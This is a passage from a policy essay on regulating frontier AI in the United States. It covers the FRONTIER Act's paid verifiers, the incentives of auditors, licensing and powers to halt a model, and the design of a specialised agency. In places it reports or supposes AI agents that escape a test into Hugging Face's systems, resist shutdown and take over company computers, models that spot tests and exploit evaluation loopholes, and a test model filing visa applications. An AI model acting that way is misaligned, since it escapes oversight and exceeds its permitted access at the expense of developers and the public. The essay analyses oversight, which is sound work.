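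The verifier can't make the developer follow its recommendations. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day if a developer fails to hire a verifier, denies it access or doesn't respond to its report, but not for failing to follow its recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap, but the bill doesn't specify how.

*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that developers would still make the first decision to release a dangerous model, despite their strong incentive to release it. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but saw much the same gap, and wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

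### Incident reports and the transition

The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours from discovering it to tell a law enforcement agency.

The 72 hours begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In Case A, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent had reached the internet. If that already counted as a "loss of control", a report would have been due about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If it didn't, the 72 hours might have begun as late as 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue for the later date.

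Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially, and an employee could presumably use this channel. But ARI complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules, and the text contains no protection against retaliation.

Timing is a more serious problem. The bill would stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents, in order to create what Obernolte's office (2026) calls a uniform national standard. ARI points out that this ban would be immediate and permanent, while a market of verifiers would take years to develop. The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then need time to review applications. The largest developers would have another year after the first suitable verifier was licensed. The bill's yearly audits would begin sooner, within a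 year of enactment, but Illinois's compulsory audits would end at once.

As Lau and colleagues describe it, Trahan's rewrite would ease this problem by leaving stricter state laws in force. A state with a strict audit law could presumably keep it while the federal verifiers were getting started. But the rewrite's audits of AI systems that help build new models would require examining how a company does research, which takes different skills from testing a finished model.

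The system also needs money. LawAI notes that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI evaluation office, which was to run the verifier scheme and the transparency rules. The July bill gives this work to the Under Secretary and specifies no budget, though Congress could provide one separately. Hadfield and Clark warn that private regulation fails when the government doesn't invest in oversight. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes followed repeated official warnings that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate.

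### The White House accord

Developers have also promised to accept auditors voluntarily. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports. Trump has encouraged industry "self-policing".

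The accord involves auditors but is not a regulatory market, because the law doesn't require companies to hire them and auditors don't need a government licence, which they could lose for bad work. If an external auditor refused to endorse a model, this might embarrass the company, but the accord couldn't legally stop it from releasing the model anyway or looking for a more agreeable auditor.

A voluntary scheme can at least start before Congress agrees on legislation, and it would give auditors experience that a later law could use. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder because it is harder to understand why more powerful models act as they do. That is a good reason to start soon, but it also suggests that compulsory audits won't be enough if auditors can't understand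 the models either.

### Whether a paid verifier will tell the truth

The main objection to private verification is that a verifier will want to please the developer that chose it and pays it. In the example with two honest verifiers, the developer gets a favourable report without bribing anyone, by choosing the verifier with the lower estimate of risk. The other verifier will understand why it lost the business, and may be less strict next year.

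Credit rating agencies are an example of how private verification can fail badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Investors relied on the ratings, but the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark add that the law deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and that the government didn't formally oversee them.

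A randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment involving 473 industrial plants, conducted with the state's environmental regulator. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

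For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could no longer reward a favourable report. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The new auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reductions came from the biggest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator because it could order them to close. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution partly because the regulator could act on them.

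The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks. It does show that the old arrangement had corrupted the audits and that auditors in the same industry reported much more truthfully under different incentives.

The FRONTIER Act adopts few of Gujarat's safeguards:

| Safeguard in Gujarat | Yearly audit | Licensed verifier |
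|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No. The developer chooses the auditor | No. The developer chooses from the licensed verifiers |
| Payment from a central fund | No. The developer pays, but the fee can't depend on the result | No. The developer pays, under conflict-of-interest rules not yet written |
| Random back-checks | None required | None required, but the government can order a repeat assessment |

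The power to order repeat assessments could become a safeguard if the Under Secretary had a second verifier test a random sample of the first one's findings every year. The bill allows new assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier ones but doesn't require any, and an underfunded office might order them only after something had gone wrong. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether verifiers were independent enough.

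Central payment would be easy to add, because the bill already charges large developers a registration fee and the government could collect money for verification in the same way. Random assignment would be harder. It could send a verifier that specialises in cyberattacks to judge a biological risk, and frequent changes of verifier would give more people access to a developer's secrets. With only three or four verifiers, it would amount to rotating them. Even then, developers would find it much harder to reward leniency, because they couldn't choose their verifier.

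### Protection from lawsuits

The bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits, as rating agencies were shielded. Nobody can sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The victim has to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. A verifier that deliberately concealed a weakness would owe no damages if the result was $10 billion in property damage and no injuries. It could lose its licence, but the bill sets no fine for lying.

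There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability. A verifier worth $50 million could never pay for a $100 billion disaster, and few organisations would enter the market if one mistake could bankrupt them. But in its statement Fathom praises a system of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", and this immunity leaves them accountable mainly through their licences. The system therefore depends heavily on an office that doesn't exist yet. A cap on damages would be a less drastic way to attract verifiers, because they would still lose money if they were careless.

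The immunity doesn't extend to developers. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, offered developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage if an approved private body had certified their models. This defence gives developers a reason to seek certification even when the law doesn't require it, but it also makes a lenient certifier much more valuable to them. If a certificate could save a developer $1 billion in damages, the developer would pay a large premium to the certifier most likely to grant it. Victims would then lose their claims because of a check they had no part in choosing.

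AB 1405, another California bill first proposed in 2025, called for AI auditors to register with a state agency and for the public to have a way to report their misconduct. Public complaints might expose an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, but they are a poor substitute for Gujarat's back-checks because outsiders rarely see enough of a frontier developer's work to know that an audit was wrong.

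Back-checks would be less conclusive for AI than they were in Gujarat, where a technician could measure the smoke from a chimney again and compare the two numbers. A second verifier could repeat a test of whether an AI agent can escape from a sealed-off computer, but it couldn't measure the chance of a catastrophe. If the two verifiers disagreed about that chance, the government would still have to decide which of them to believe.

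## Licensing and the power to halt a model

When two verifiers disagree about a model, the developer will want to release it while the government decides which verifier to believe. A licensing rule would make the developer wait, because licensing forbids an activity until a public authority approves it. Most rules that people confuse with licensing let the developer go ahead in the meantime.

### What happens if the authority does nothing

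Suppose a developer does everything a rule requires, and the authority never responds. What the developer can do next depends on the kind of rule:

| Rule | What the developer must do | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the authority who it is | The developer can carry on |
| Notification | Tell the authority about a particular model or training run | The developer can go ahead, either at once or after a waiting period |
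| Voluntary pre-release testing | Nothing, though it may offer its model for testing | The developer can release the model |
| Licensing | Apply, and show that it meets a standard | The developer can't go ahead |
| Halt order | Nothing until it receives an order | The developer can carry on |

A ban is stricter than licensing because the authority cannot approve exceptions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, for example, plan a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their definition includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance.

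The default also determines who bears the burden of proof. Licensing requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough, while a power to issue halt orders requires the government to show that the model is too dangerous. If the evidence is too weak to show either, the model stays off the market under licensing but stays on it under a halt power. Evidence about catastrophic risk is often that weak, so the default may matter more than the exact wording of the safety standard.

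A rule can look like licensing but allow a product to be sold unless the regulator objects. Under an American law of 1938, a company had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but it could start selling after 60 days if the FDA hadn't objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, drug companies have had to wait for approval.

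The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI. Under the plan, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If developers released 12 models in a year and CAISI had the staff to evaluate eight, four would be released without a finished evaluation. Licensing would instead delay those four models, which might be safe.

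Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The developer could then go ahead unless a qualified agency extended the wait, so the proposal is closer to notification than to licensing.

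### What a government could license

A government could license the developer itself, the training of a model, its use inside the company or its release.

A licence for the developer would work like a bank's charter. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that AI companies worth $1 billion or more should need Congress's approval to operate (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Smaller companies would need a charter from a new federal authority. The government could attach conditions to charters about a company's security and management, which matter for all its models. But a charter would last ten years, and a company could replace its models many times in that period, so Jayapal would also require separate approval for each high-risk system.

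An authority has to grant a training licence before the model exists, so it has nothing to test. It can consider how much computation the developer plans to use, how good the developer's security is and how its earlier models behaved. This is weak evidence, but a training licence is the most direct way to prevent Case C, in which agents take over a company's computers before any customer has used the model.

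After training a model, a company would need a licence before using it internally. ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment. The authority would need test results to decide whether to approve a model, but testing can itself cause harm, as in Case A, where the intrusion into Hugging Face happened during a test. One answer is to allow testing before the model is licensed, under approved security conditions. Drug law similarly lets a company begin human trials 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects.

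Most proposals concern release. Release is the last moment when a single company holds every copy of an open-weight model. A release licence therefore suits Case B, in which a stranger alters a published model to make a pathogen, but it would do nothing about Cases A and C.

### The argument for licensing

The argument for licensing the release of frontier models has four premises:

1. After release, nobody can undo some of the harm a dangerous model might do.
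2. Tests can detect the danger before release.
3. A public authority can judge the tests.
4. Waiting for its decision costs less than mistakenly releasing a dangerous model.

The premise about irreversible harm is clearly true of open weights, because nobody can recall the copies. It is less clearly true of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. But that helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Deaths from a pathogen would also be permanent, whatever kind of model helped to make it. The premise therefore supports licensing the publication of weights more strongly than licensing every new chatbot.

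The premise about testing has become harder to defend in 2026. In February, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had saturated the company's cyber evaluations, meaning that it did too well on them for testers to measure how much more it could do. When a model fails such a test, the result is reassuring, because a model that can't break into a simple system probably can't break into a power company. Once a model succeeds, testers have to ask whether its safeguards would stop people from misusing this ability and whether the model would ever use it unprompted, both of which are much harder to test.

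Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. Testers can sometimes see why a model behaved well by reading its written reasoning, as investigators did with OpenAI's agents after the July attack. But according to AP, advocates of regulation say that newer systems work more autonomously and are less transparent about their internal reasoning.

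Tests can still show that a model is dangerous, but they are getting worse at showing that one is safe. This is a problem for licensing, which requires the developer to show safety. A licence granted on weak proof would give little assurance, but if the authority insisted on strong proof, it might have to refuse nearly every new frontier model. Supporters of a pause would welcome the refusals, but others would reasonably object that they amounted to a ban Congress hadn't openly debated.

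The authority only has to judge whether the developer's evidence is good enough, so it doesn't need to be better than the developer at finding dangers. The FDA does this with trials that drug companies run. But the FDA can rely on an accepted method, comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. Nobody has an equivalent method for measuring the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. An AI authority could refuse an obviously careless application, but it would struggle to choose between two serious experts who disagreed.

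Whether licensing does more good than harm depends partly on how accurate the tests are. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous one does $100 billion of harm on average. A test catches eight of the ten but also wrongly fails 50 safe models, at a cost of $5 billion each in delayed benefits. Licensing then prevents $800 billion of harm and costs $250 billion. If the test caught only two of the ten, licensing would prevent $200 billion of harm and still cost $250 billion. These figures leave out the cost of making the other 940 safe models wait for approval.

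If a dangerous model would do $10 trillion of harm on average, however, catching two would prevent $20 trillion of harm, and even the poor test would be well worth using. The argument is therefore strongest for the largest harms, as long as dangerous models aren't extremely rare, though nobody knows how rare they are.

### What critics say about licensing

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and ten colleagues, including the law professor Daniel Ho and the computer scientist Percy Liang, assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argued that proposed AI regulations often don't fit the harms that motivate them, and that the goals of regulation can conflict. For example, an authority that had to make models safe, accurate, private and unbiased would have to choose when improving one of these made another worse. They also doubted that governments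 had the technical tools and staff to make such schemes work.

A licence limited to catastrophic risk avoids many of the conflicts between goals, because the authority doesn't have to consider whether a model is biased or inaccurate. But it can still be poorly matched to the harm. After the July attack, a legislature might well respond by licensing releases, even though OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. The criticism about staff and tools is harder to answer, given what has happened to the tests since 2024. It also applies to other forms of regulation, but it affects licensing more because an overloaded authority delays every applicant.

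A more common charge is that licences protect big companies from competition. Suppose an application costs $20 million. That is 0.1 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 per cent of the money available to a start-up that has raised $50 million. CSIS notes that OpenAI's public support for licensing powerful models in 2023 made people suspicious of its motives. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as arguing that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and shut everyone else out.

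Thresholds can exempt small companies from the cost of licensing. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework Anthropic published in June would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. But a company that had just passed the threshold would still face the full cost, so licensing could protect the leaders from their closest rivals. That may be justified if those rivals' models are just as dangerous.

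Anthropic seems less likely than critics suggest to want licensing as a way to keep competitors out. The bill it circulated in Congress in the autumn did not require licences for models, or even for evaluators. A company with that motive would presumably have included them.

Licensing would burden open models more than closed ones. A developer that hosts its own model can accept a licence that requires it to monitor users and withdraw the model if the authority changes its mind. A developer that publishes weights can't promise either, so a cautious authority would refuse it more often. This follows from the premise about irreversible harm, and it counts against licensing only if that premise is wrong. Still, licensing would hurt defenders who rely on open models, as Hugging Face did in July.

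American licensing also can't stop a foreign company from publishing similar weights. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that's right, refusing an American developer a licence might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year. The delay could be useful, but only if somebody used it for work such as repairing software or stockpiling vaccines.

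### Proposals from 2017 to 2026

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed an early version of licensing in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He thought tort and criminal law couldn't handle complex algorithms, and wanted a federal agency to regulate them. The agency could classify algorithms by design, complexity and potential for harm, keep the more dangerous ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective, and impose disclosure requirements and limits on use.

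The comparison with drugs is less helpful for general-purpose models. A drug company applies to sell a product for a particular disease, so the FDA can ask whether it works and whether the benefits outweigh the side effects. A frontier model has millions of uses and no prescribed way of using it. An authority could still test it for a few abilities that could lead to catastrophe, but it would have to drop most of Tutt's requirement that algorithms be effective.

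Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, took a narrower approach in 2023. They discussed requiring licences to release frontier models, and possibly to train them, as governments already do for other high-risk activities such as aviation. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of the time, but might become justified if models posed severe enough risks to public safety and weaker rules were inadequate.

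Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called for an independent licensing body in a framework published in September 2023. Their more cautious Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To deploy such a model, a developer would have to take part and supply the information the department requests, but apparently wouldn't have to pass the tests. A developer that had complied could go ahead even if the department never finished testing, so the bill would establish compulsory testing rather than licensing.

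Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, returned to licensing with the MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December 2026 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), advanced AI models would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before release. Independent verification organisations would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act. The bill wouldn't preempt stronger state laws.

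Schiff argues that companies can't police themselves because too much profit is at stake and each fears falling behind the others. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he called this a collective action problem. Licensing could help, because a careful company loses less by waiting if its competitors have to wait too. It would help less with foreign competitors, who wouldn't need an American licence for models they kept in their own countries.

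Senator Schiff also praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). These monitors could see problems during training. If the approval in his bill applies only to release, the regulator would need a separate power to act on what they saw.

### The order and the suspension of June 2026

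The Trump administration has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, or decline and release it anyway. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Ten days later the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models. It used export controls, the laws that restrict what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the suspension began on 12 June, the government lifted it on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

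Export controls generally work by requiring a licence for particular goods or technology. If the Commerce Department requires a licence and doesn't respond to a company's application, the company can't export. The government disclaimed licensing in its AI policy, then stopped a model under a law that is largely a licensing system. This may be why Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as, in effect, formalising the administration's current approach. Developers have good reason to take part in a voluntary review if the government has just shown that it can take a model off the market.

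The suspension showed that the government could act quickly, without a new law and before any catastrophe. But Congress wrote export law to control access by foreigners, and it is a poor fit for domestic safety. The restrictions can affect a public chatbot because some of its users are foreign. They would be much less suited to a model that only American staff used inside an American laboratory, even if that model were about to escape.

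Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, criticised the department for having to make awkward use of an export law over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. He wanted Congress to create a proper power for such cases.

The suspension also raised the question of fairness. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Even if officials acted purely for safety in June, outsiders couldn't easily tell, because export law contains no standard for when an AI model is too dangerous. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the court review that usually applies to agencies, so a company that suspects a political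 motive has few ways to challenge the decision.

### Who may halt a model, and on what proof

New proposals would replace this improvised power with one written for AI, but they differ on who decides and what they need to show:

| Power | Who decides | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | No standard specific to AI safety |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A covered incident outside structured testing |
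| California proposal | The state | Imminent danger that the developer can't or won't contain |
| Anthropic's AEGIS draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

(The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill, would both let the Commerce Secretary issue halt orders.)

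Politico published a leaked copy of AEGIS, a bill Anthropic circulated in Congress, on 16 October. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. A judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. States could not suspend a model on the grounds of catastrophic risk.

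A judge helps protect a company from officials who want to punish it. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of a "capricious executive branch", which is understandable given the June suspension. But judges know less about AI than a specialised agency would, and a judge who can't defer to experts has to decide which of them to believe. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the government loses and the model stays available.

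The draft also requires the judge to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that it doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model alone. Suppose a halt would cost $3 billion and had a 1-in-100 chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected benefit would be $10 billion, but the draft directs the judge to consider only the $3 billion cost. Courts normally weigh both sides before granting this kind of order, so a judge might do so anyway, but it would be easy to add the harm of not acting to the bill.

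Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Hashim says it has good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. His complaint that it is too rigid seems more serious, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the states would lose much of their power to fill the gap.

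Anthropic soon promised changes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company called its wording on preemption "not precise enough". Amodei went further on 30 November and published principles for legislation. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, they would let the government use a defined administrative process to block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable. That sounds as if an agency would decide, though a court could still review the decision. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei now opposes broad preemption.

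Under American law, the Federal Aviation Administration can immediately suspend an airline's or a pilot's certificate in an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate board to review whether there was an emergency, and the board has five days to decide. A similar rule for AI would let an agency halt a model before it had proved its whole case, but would prevent it from keeping the model off the market for weeks without convincing a separate board that there was an emergency.

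A power that applies only to imminent danger would work poorly in Case B. When the developer publishes the model's weights, the attack is still a year away and the attacker may not have thought of it yet, so a judge could honestly find that no danger was imminent. By the time it was, the weights would be on a stranger's computer and an order to the developer would achieve nothing. Requiring a licence to publish would work better, because the authority could refuse one without predicting when someone would misuse the model.

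California's proposed power to halt a model has the same limit. The state could use it only if the developer can't or won't contain the danger, which gives companies a reason to act first, but the state has to find out about the danger in time. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Governor Newsom wanted the legislature to pass the proposal before he left office.

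Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would not cover Case A, even though he introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI was testing a model it hadn't released. The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so a new model could be on the market for months before the bill applied to it.

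The bill would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That threat would be useless in Case C, because the staff have already tried and failed to shut the agents down. A more important provision would require companies to have in place, before anything went wrong, a working way to stop their systems. If Congress extended that duty to models still in training, and someone regularly checked that the shutdown method worked, it might prevent Case C.

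## A specialised agency

Someone has to check that a developer's shutdown method works, settle disagreements between verifiers and decide whether a danger is imminent. Many proposals would give these jobs to an agency that specialises in AI. In Scherer's early and detailed proposal from 2016, the agency would certify AI systems as safe. It could not ban anything, but companies that sold uncertified systems would face stricter liability.

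### Certificates and liability

Scherer called his statute the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. The agency would have a policy arm and a certification arm. The policy arm would be a board that the executive appoints and the legislature approves. It would write the rules and define AI, and the legislature would have to ratify the definition because it determines the extent of the agency's power. The certification arm would review systems that companies want to sell. Applicants would submit their test results, complete source code and any other information relevant to safety, and the agency would then run its own tests. It could limit a certification to particular uses.

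If a certified system hurts someone, the victim has to prove negligence. If the system is uncertified, every company that developed, distributed, sold or operated it is strictly liable, and the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them.

Suppose an AI system that runs a city's water pumps has a 1 in 10 chance of shutting them down and causing $100 million in damage. Without a certificate, the developer pays however careful it was, so its expected liability is $10 million. With a certificate, it pays only if the victims prove negligence. If a careful developer would lose such a case one time in five, its expected liability falls to $2 million, a saving of $8 million. A careless developer that would lose four times in five would save only $2 million. If getting the certificate costs $5 million in testing, paperwork and delay, only the careful developer will apply.

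The careless developer then remains strictly liable for everything, and so do the companies that sell or operate its system. A water company that expects to share the liability has good reason to buy the certified system instead.

Victims are worse off if the system is certified, because in four cases out of five they would get nothing from the careful developer. Scherer's agency would run a compensation fund, but only for people who win their case when all the companies responsible are insolvent. The fund would at least give the agency a financial stake in its mistakes, whereas the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would largely lack one. The agency would also have to publish a report, like those that follow plane crashes, after each successful negligence suit over the design of a certified system.

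The incentive is much weaker for catastrophes. The firm worth $5 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, but it can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability without a certificate is $5 million. With a certificate, its expected liability would be $1 million if it again lost one case in five. The certificate would save the firm $4 million but cost $5 million, so the firm wouldn't apply, even though the expected harm is $100 million.

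Certificates also suit finished products better than models that people keep changing. If someone has altered a certified system, Scherer proposes that a judge decide before trial at what point it stopped matching the certified version. Companies responsible for the system before that point would keep their protection, and those responsible for the changes would be strictly liable. In Case B, the pathogen made with an open-weight model, this could leave the victims with a claim against a stranger who cannot pay. Scherer also suggests that a developer should lose its protection if it sells to a distributor without forbidding modifications. This rule might help, but the agency would have to extend it to developers that give their weights away.

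### An agency that only advises

In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), written for the Brookings Institution, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed an agency with even less power than the one Scherer later proposed. He argued that each part of the government was dealing with robots separately, with too few people who understood them. For example, when Toyota drivers reported sudden acceleration, transport officials had to ask NASA engineers to help investigate the cars' electronics.

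Calo's commission would bring such experts together. They would advise other agencies on technologies such as drones and driverless cars, help legislators and courts, and support research. The commission would not write binding rules or approve products.

This is a cheap way to build up knowledge, and companies have less reason to pressure a body that can't give them orders. But advice works only if someone with authority acts on it. Before July 2026, Calo's experts might have told OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely, but OpenAI could have ignored them, and no American regulator had clear authority over tests of an unreleased model. An advisory commission would work better alongside a regulator than instead of one.

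### The main design choices

Congress could create a new agency or give the work to an existing department. Recent bills would give it to Commerce, Homeland Security or Energy. Under a programme that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, the Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. The department already protects nuclear secrets and has scientific laboratories, so it could probably start sooner than a new agency. But its leaders have many other responsibilities, so AI could easily become a low priority.

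California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, according to the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

A new agency would have to work alongside existing ones. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, points out that the Federal Trade Commission already applies its rules on deceptive business practices to AI, and that the FDA has issued guidance on AI in medical devices. An agency for all AI would have to take over some of this work or share it. An agency confined to frontier models would overlap less and need fewer staff, but it could miss a small, specialised but dangerous model. Scherer notes that an agency's design is flexible mainly before the agency exists, because legislatures fix its structure and procedures in the founding law. Congress should therefore let a frontier agency update the definition of a frontier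 model, including by lowering its thresholds.

The agency would also need people who can test models. It could hire private verifiers for much of the testing but would still need enough experts of its own to tell when a verifier was wrong. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where pay is much higher. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year. If frontier specialists cost $1 million each, a budget of $100 million would pay for at most 100 of them, with nothing left for computers. Congress lets several financial regulators pay more than the ordinary scale, and it could let this agency do the same.

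The agency's funding could come from the federal budget or from the companies. Charter fees would fund Representative Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Authority, Broadband Breakfast reports. Fees would protect the agency from a Congress that wanted to defund it. With only five large developers, though, each would supply a fifth of the budget, so the law should make the fees compulsory and independent of the agency's decisions.

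### What exists in December 2026

Four government bodies already do part of this work:

| Body | Power over developers | Staff and leadership | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | None. It tests models by agreement | An office in the Commerce Department | Testing agreements with five major developers |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | None. It tests models by agreement | More than 100 technical staff | Tests of frontier models before release since 2024 |
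| AI Office (European Union) | It can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines or withdrawals | More than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom work on frontier models | Full enforcement powers only since August 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force (United States) | No new legal powers | Four senior officials lead it | A charter, a planned reporting system and a deadline for hiring auditors |

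CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains that he could do this on his own because Congress has never authorised the office. Hatheway notes that industry sources told The New York Times that CAISI had been "sidelined". The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI a legal basis, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that those provisions would have expired after three years. An office that needs Congress to renew it so soon may struggle to recruit, and each renewal would give companies a chance to lobby for a weaker version.

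The British institute has more technical experience than most regulators. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. It can tell a developer about such a weakness, but it can't order the developer to fix it or delay a release. Companies also have some control over what it sees, because they decide whether to give it access.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and is the only one of the four with strong legal powers over frontier developers. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. This suggests that companies take the office seriously, but it does not show that European law clearly required a report about a model that OpenAI never meant to release. It is too early to say whether the office will use its powers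 well.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, held its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has until mid-February to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system through which laboratories would report hacks and other incidents. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules.

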